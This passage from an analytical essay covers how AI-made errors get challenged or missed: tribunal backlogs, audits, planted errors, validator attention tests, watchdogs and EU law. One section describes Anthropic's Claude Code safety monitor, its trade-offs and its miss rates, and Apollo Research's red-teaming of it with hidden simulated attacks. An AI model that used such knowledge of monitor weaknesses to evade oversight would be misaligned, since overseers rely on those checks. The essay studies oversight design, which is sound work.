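AI also makes challenges easier to write, which doesn't always help people with a strong case. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. When an appeal takes an afternoon to write, 50 people with good cases and 45 with bad ones appeal. A tribunal that can hear 200 appeals hears all 95 and corrects 50 errors.

Then AI tools make appeals very easy to write, and 90 people with good cases and 450 with bad ones appeal. If the tribunal still hears only 200, chosen without regard to merit, it corrects about 33 errors, so fewer people get a remedy than before even though more have appealed. A quick filter that removed half the bad appeals and none of the good ones would raise the number of corrected errors to about 57.

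Something like this may be happening in Britain's employment tribunals, although most of the claims concern employers' decisions, not AI outputs. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* reports that single claims rose by 39% in 2025/26, while the number of cases the tribunals closed fell by 12%. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims reached 64,000, and judges warned that AI was making submissions more numerous and more complex. Requests for emergency orders, such as reinstating a dismissed worker, have increased more than a hundredfold from about 20 a year.

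Complaints have grown longer too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian, says most complaints to British local authorities are now up to ten times as long, and one ran to about 200 pages. Some cite foreign precedents that don't apply, but staff still have to read these complaints in case they contain a real grievance. Some bodies have responded with word limits and fixed forms, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft replies.

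The extra challenges seem to be weaker on average. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54%, partly because AI tools had referred people to the office. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that inquiries rose only 19%, to 492, so inquiries per 100 complaints fell from about 18 to 14. In New Zealand, a tenant used AI to claim $40,000 from a landlord and won $80, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*.

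AI isn't the only reason for rising caseloads. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that British tribunals for special educational needs and for asylum receive two to four times as many appeals as they did five years ago, in large part because people have asked the state for more decisions. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) say institutions now have to ask about AI's contribution. Some of the growth may also come from people with good cases who previously didn't know how to complain.

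For software flaws, even perfect sorting might not be enough. If an AI tool reports 500 flaws a month, all of them real, in a program whose volunteers can repair 50, then 5,400 known flaws will be waiting for repair after a year. Whoever runs the tool may gain a reputation for finding flaws, while the volunteers do the repairs.

### Whose interests the checker serves

The company that makes an AI system often also runs the checker and decides how strict it is. In the Claude Code example, adding the second stage avoids about 8,090 mistaken blocks and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, or roughly 780 fewer mistaken blocks for each additional dangerous action. If the delay from a mistaken block costs 10 cents, the second stage is worthwhile only if each additional dangerous action does less than about $78 of damage on average.

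Deleting a company's database would cost far more than that. But a stricter monitor might protect fewer people, because users who find it annoying can switch it off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. It has stopped charging subscribers for the monitor's computing costs, which removes one reason to avoid the monitor. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

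Anthropic has an interest in preventing disasters, since they would drive customers away. Its interest is weaker when the harm falls on somebody who isn't a customer, such as a person whose private details an agent publishes by mistake. That person is harmed when nobody catches the mistake, gains nothing from a faster agent, and has no say in how speed is weighed against catching mistakes.

Outside testers can reduce the conflict of interest. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor with simulated dangerous actions and kept some of them secret so that Anthropic could not just adjust the monitor to pass. After Anthropic made changes, the monitor's miss rate on all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still decided what to change and published the results itself.

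A company may profit from its AI system's errors. A health insurer, for example, has more reason to run an AI checker on its approvals than on its denials. A patient would have more reason to check the denials with their own AI model, but that model can read only the records the patient can obtain.

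## What keeps errors under review when nobody has a reason to challenge?

Making errors easier to check for doesn't help if the only person who sees an error benefits from it, or if the person it harms never learns of the decision. In those cases, someone has to review outputs without waiting for an objection. The main ways to do this are to audit outputs at random, test checkers to keep them alert, pay people to challenge on others' behalf, and make some reviews automatic. Telling people that an AI system has made a decision about them also helps.

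### Random audits

Landis works out how often a rollup would have to audit claims at random to deter a proposer from cheating. Let *z* be the proposer's gain from a false claim that gets through, *s* the penalty for one that doesn't, and *p* the chance of an audit. If an honest claim earns zero, cheating loses money on average when

(1 − *p*)*z* − *ps* < 0, which means *p* > *z* ÷ (*z* + *s*)

If the gain is 24 times the penalty, as in Landis's main example, the auditor must examine more than 96% of claims, which saves little over examining them all. Examining more than 9.1% is enough if the penalty is ten times the gain.

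The checker in the inspection game checked at the same rate, but kept checking only because the proposer sometimes cheated. An auditor who commits to a rate in advance keeps checking even when every claim is honest, so the proposer never gains by starting to cheat.

Audits therefore deter small, repeated cheating more easily than a single huge theft. If a garage gains $50 by keeping quiet when software wrongly passes a polluting car, and risks a $5,000 fine, about a 1% chance of an audit is enough to make silence unprofitable. Deterring a proposer who could steal $1 billion from a rollup, and would lose a $7.2 million deposit if caught, requires a 99.3% chance of an audit.

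These rates assume that the auditor never misses a false claim. An auditor who catches only half of the false claims they examine has to examine twice as many claims, or 18.2% of them when the penalty is ten times the gain. If the gain is as large as the penalty, such an auditor can't deter cheating even by examining every claim.

No penalty deters an AI system from a mistake that nobody intended. An audit of 2% of outputs corrects about 2% of such errors, so its main value is as a measurement. The number of outputs to sample, for 95% confidence, is roughly

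*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *h*²

where *e* is the error rate and *h* is the margin of error. Estimating a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 outputs. At $20 each, that costs $30,000, whether the system produces 100,000 outputs or 100 million. Rare errors are harder to measure. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points takes about 15,000 outputs and costs $300,000.

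Much smaller samples can reveal a very high error rate. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed 85% of the unappealed fraud findings that its computer had made alone. If staff had re-examined 100 of those findings at random in 2014, by the same standards, they would probably have reversed between 78 and 92.

An operator can also direct audits to the outputs least likely to attract challenges. In the earlier insurance example, 5% of approvals were wrong, compared with about 0.5% of unchallenged denials. An audit of 500 approvals would find about 25 errors, while an audit of 500 unchallenged denials would find two or three.

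The operator usually pays for audits and may prefer not to know the result. TAO, the protocol for checking AI computations, funds them partly from users' fees instead. A regulator could also charge the operator for each error an audit finds. If an error does $500 of harm and the audit covers 2% of outputs, a charge of $25,000 per error found makes each error cost the operator $500 on average. That gives the operator a reason to test its system properly, although one unlucky sample could be very expensive for a small company.

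### Planted errors

A designer can keep checkers at work when real errors are rare by adding false outputs on purpose.

The improved model described earlier was wrong 0.9% of the time, just below the 1% error rate at which a checker with $500 at stake breaks even on a $5 check. If the designer adds 11 false outputs to every 10,000, the checker faces 101 errors in 10,011 outputs, slightly more than 1%. Checking every output is now profitable, so the checker also finds the 90 real errors. If the whole $500 is a reward, the designer pays $5,500 for the planted errors.

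A much better model makes the method expensive. With a real error rate of 0.01%, the designer has to plant about 100 errors and pay about $50,000 in rewards to catch one real error. Catching it is worthwhile only if it would do more than $50,000 of damage.

The larger the reward for catching an error, the less often errors have to appear. In Mamageishvili and Felten's rollup example, one planted error in 1.1 million claims would be enough, because catching it earns $1 million and missing it costs $100,000. At one claim an hour, that is one planted error every 126 years, and few people would keep checking for a prize that distant. A $1,000 reward for one claim in 1,000 costs the designer about the same, roughly $1 per claim, and somebody wins it every six weeks.

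Planted errors also have to look like real ones. Landis notes that if only the rollup's own foundation makes deliberate mistakes, validators may check only the foundation's claims. Somebody must also pay the penalties when validators catch the planted errors. Landis suggests instead hiding rewards in correct outputs, as "Easter eggs" that only a proper check would reveal. If a check costs $1, a $1,000 reward in every thousandth output covers the cost on average, and there are no planted errors to slip through. Landis doesn't explain how to hide such a reward, which seems hard in a medical summary, for example.

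Truebit, an early system for outsourcing blockchain computations, included planted errors in its design, which Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner called forced errors in their 2017 proposal. The protocol occasionally required the person solving a task to submit a wrong answer, without penalty, and paid a jackpot to whoever caught it. Each additional claimant halved the payment per claimant, so two received half the jackpot each and three received a quarter each. This meant that a person gained nothing by claiming through several accounts.

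Another reason to plant errors is that people overlook things they rarely see, according to research on baggage screening. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These volunteers had no reason to shirk a demanding check, so a larger reward might not fix the problem.

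Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and then tell the screener that the weapon was a test. An experiment published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 supports this general approach. Short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, helped volunteers keep finding targets when they became rare again. But the volunteers missed fewer rare targets mostly because they became more willing to say that a target was present, which also produces more false alarms. Reviewers of AI outputs may behave the same way, so planted errors could lead them to reject more correct outputs.

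A planted error in a live system can hurt people. A false denial of medical care may delay treatment even if the designer withdraws it the next day. Suppose a designer plants 100 errors to catch one real one, the checkers miss ten of the planted errors, and the designer fails to withdraw one in 20 of those. On average, half an error reaches users, which cancels about half the benefit of catching the real one. It is much safer to add the false case to the reviewers' queue without letting it affect anybody, as airports do with fictional weapons.

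### Attention tests

A designer can also test whether a checker has done the work without creating any false output. Lee's random tests of rollup validators, described earlier, do this by asking for two numbers derived from the transactions. Every validator has a reason to check constantly, even if the proposer is always honest, when

*c* ≤ *πF* ÷ *N*

where *c* is the cost of checking one result, *π* is the chance of a test after each result, *F* is the fine for failing, and *N* is the number of validators. The right-hand side is the fine a lazy validator can expect to pay per result.

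Lee assumes that running a validator costs $600 a month and that the rollup posts a result every ten minutes, so checking one result costs about 14 cents. With ten validators and a $498 fine, a test after 0.28% of results is enough. That is about one test every 2.5 days, or one every 25 days for each validator. Lee gives 75 days, but that figure matches a monthly cost of $200, not $600. With 100 validators, the tests would have to be ten times as frequent or the fine ten times as large.

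In Lee's model, tests on honest results keep validators working. Those validators catch fraud even if a dishonest proposer manages to avoid a test whenever it posts a false result.

The tests cost very little, since a validator who passes only submits one short transaction. But ten validators still spend $6,000 a month on checking, and they will leave if their other income doesn't cover it. Mamageishvili and Felten account for this cost in a version of the test that pays validators for passing. If a check costs $1 and posting an answer costs 50 cents, paying each validator $100.50 on 1% of claims just covers its costs. With 12 validators and one claim an hour, the payments would total about $106,000 a year.

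Mamageishvili and Felten's test is also harder to cheat than Lee's. Under Lee's scheme, the chosen validator learns about the test before answering, so a lazy one might copy the numbers from someone else's computer. In theirs, each validator combines the correct result with a secret it shares with the proposer. The combination determines whether the validator must post a message, so a validator who hasn't worked out the result can't tell whether to respond. The proposer can report a wrong response and receive half the fine.

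Passing a test shows that a validator follows the rollup, but not that it could win a dispute. Lee cites a 2024 incident at the rollup Kroma, involving misconfigured software, as a reminder that filing a fraud proof can fail for reasons other than inattention. Attention tests for human reviewers would have a similar weakness. Asking a reviewer for the date on page nine of a patient's file can show that they opened it, but gives little evidence of whether they judged it well.

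### People whose job is to challenge

A public advocate could investigate electricity bills that overcharge a million customers by 30 cents each. A levy of two cents per bill would raise $20,000, enough to check 1,000 bills at $20 each. Checking a few dozen would probably reveal an error that affects every bill. Some US states already employ advocates to represent customers when a utility asks to raise its prices.

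The EU's Digital Services Act gives a similar role to trusted flaggers. A national regulator can grant this status to an organisation that has expertise in illegal content and is independent of the platforms. Platforms must give priority to the organisation's reports, and it must publish an account of its work each year. The regulator can withdraw the status if the reports are often inaccurate. This helps when people who come across an illegal post gain little from reporting it. It doesn't help authors whose posts a platform wrongly removes, and the status brings no payment, so the work has to be funded some other way.

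The best evidence that organisations like these find real errors is the 68% success rate, described earlier, of three civil society groups at Appeals Centre Europe. But the groups chose their own cases, and platforms seem to have carried out few of the centre's rulings. Expert challengers therefore seem better at finding errors than at getting them corrected.

How these challengers are paid affects which errors they look for. Suppose a watchdog receives $100 for each successful challenge. Easy cases take an hour and succeed 90% of the time, while hard ones take ten hours and succeed 60% of the time. The watchdog earns $90 an hour from easy cases and $6 an hour from hard ones, so it will skip the hard ones. A salary removes this bias but also removes the reward for finding anything. One way to address this is to pay a salary and assign some cases at random, so that the watchdog also carries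 out an audit.

Capture is harder to prevent. A watchdog that relies on an AI company for funding or access to data may avoid embarrassing it, and one that relies on a government may concentrate on errors the government dislikes. Several watchdogs with different funders would reduce this risk, though they would duplicate some work.

The money a collective lawsuit recovers can cover its costs. If a suit over the electricity bills costs $100,000 and has a 60% chance of recovering the full $300,000, its expected gain after costs is $80,000, even though each customer's expected recovery is only 18 cents. The company can credit customers on their next bill, which avoids the cost of sending a million small payments.

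Approved organisations can now enforce the EU's AI Act through collective actions, according to the annotated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These actions protect consumers, so they may not help people who complain about a hiring decision. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is less to sue over for now.

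Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act can also complain to a national authority, even if the violation didn't affect them. That could help with errors that benefit everyone involved except a third party. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and in some countries it isn't clear where to send one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the July 2026 amendments, several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

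### Review without an objection

Some rules send a case to a reviewer automatically, as with Texas essays near a grade boundary and denials that Medicare Advantage insurers uphold on appeal. Such rules help people who are too ill, poor or discouraged to pursue a case themselves.

The simplest rule of this kind is to have a person review every decision above a certain value. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a review costs $20, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Review then pays for itself when an error would do more than $1,250 of harm ($20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8)). The operator normally pays for the review, and smaller errors stay unreviewed.

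The threshold depends heavily on how carefully people review. In the study of Claude Code described earlier, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, review would justify its cost only for decisions worth more than about $7,350. A threshold also gives operators a reason to split up decisions. If the rule covered decisions worth more than $10,000, an insurer could avoid it by approving or denying a $16,000 nursing stay one week at a time.

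Another rule would require an operator that loses one challenge to correct every similar case. The company that overcharged 200 customers by $400 each would refund two of them on average if each had a 1% chance of winning a dispute. If one successful dispute obliged it to refund everybody, there would be an 87% chance that all 200 got their money back. In Michigan, a single successful appeal about averaged wages could have led the agency to find thousands of other mistakes.

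However, the rule gives customers more reason to wait for someone else to object, as in the volunteer's dilemma. It also raises the company's risk on the first dispute from $400 to $80,000, so the company will fight harder or quietly refund one customer without admitting a mistake. The duty should therefore apply to any refund that points to a shared fault, and an independent person should decide which cases are similar.

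The AI Act contains a limited version of this idea. If an authority finds that a system breaks the Act's rules, the operator must correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU. These provisions don't require anyone to reopen decisions that the systems have already influenced.

### Notice and explanation

With notice, people know there is a decision to challenge, and an explanation makes that decision easier to check. Suppose 10% of a lender's rejections are wrong, and an applicant who knows about an error gains $340 on average by contesting it. Checking a rejection is then worth $34 on average to the applicant. Nobody will check if it takes $100 of research, but checking is worthwhile if the lender sends an explanation that takes $10 of time to read and verify. An explanation can also prevent pointless challenges by showing applicants that the lender was right.

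Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. If a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Other articles require companies to disclose that they make such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic behind them.

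Article 22 generally stops applying once a human takes a real part in the decision, which gives companies a reason to add a person who merely approves what the software recommends. Courts have narrowed this loophole. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, finding that human involvement in the decisions had been little more than symbolic. That year the EU's highest court also held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

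Turki (2026) mentions in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that Uber drivers have also used their right to a copy of their personal data to defend their rights as workers. These requests can supply the evidence a challenger lacks, although most people probably need a union or another organisation to help them interpret the data.

These rights may soon change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the proposal could make automated decisions the default in areas such as employment and credit. It also objects that companies could refuse or charge for a data request that is not exclusively about data protection. A company might then refuse a request from a dismissed driver who wants evidence for an employment case.

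National governments seem less keen to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft of their joint position dropped the proposed changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the next step was negotiation over the final law. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in late 2026.

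Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and an organisation bases it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit. People who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

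It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not postpone Article 86. But they postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the systems Article 86 covers. The text of the amendments on EUR-Lex gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

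The same delay affects the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. Until that duty applies, many people won't know they have anything to ask about. Even after December 2027, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly. In EUR-Lex's text, the exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so an employer that buys an unchanged 2027 hiring system in 2029 may owe applicants no explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

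Both laws still depend on the affected person to act. A right to an explanation is no help against an error in that person's favour, and few people would use it over a loss of 30 cents.

### Which remedy suits which error

| Why nobody challenges | Most suitable remedy | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only person who sees the error benefits | Random audit of favourable decisions | Operator | Corrects only the errors in the sample |
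| The person harmed doesn't know about the decision | Notice and explanation, backed by random audits | Operator | People still have to act on the notice |
| Many people each lose very little | Public advocate, collective action, or correction of all similar cases | Customers through a levy, or the operator if it loses | Challengers may choose easy cases |
| Everyone involved gains and an outsider loses | Random audit with a large penalty | Regulator | The penalty may be too small to deter |
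| Only an expert could see the error | Compulsory expert review above a certain value | Operator | Reviewers may approve too readily |
| The person harmed can't afford or manage a challenge | Automatic review, or a representative | Operator or public funds | Representatives may be scarce |
| Errors are too rare for checkers to keep looking | Planted errors or attention tests | Designer, or checkers through fines | Planted errors can escape, and tests don't measure judgement |
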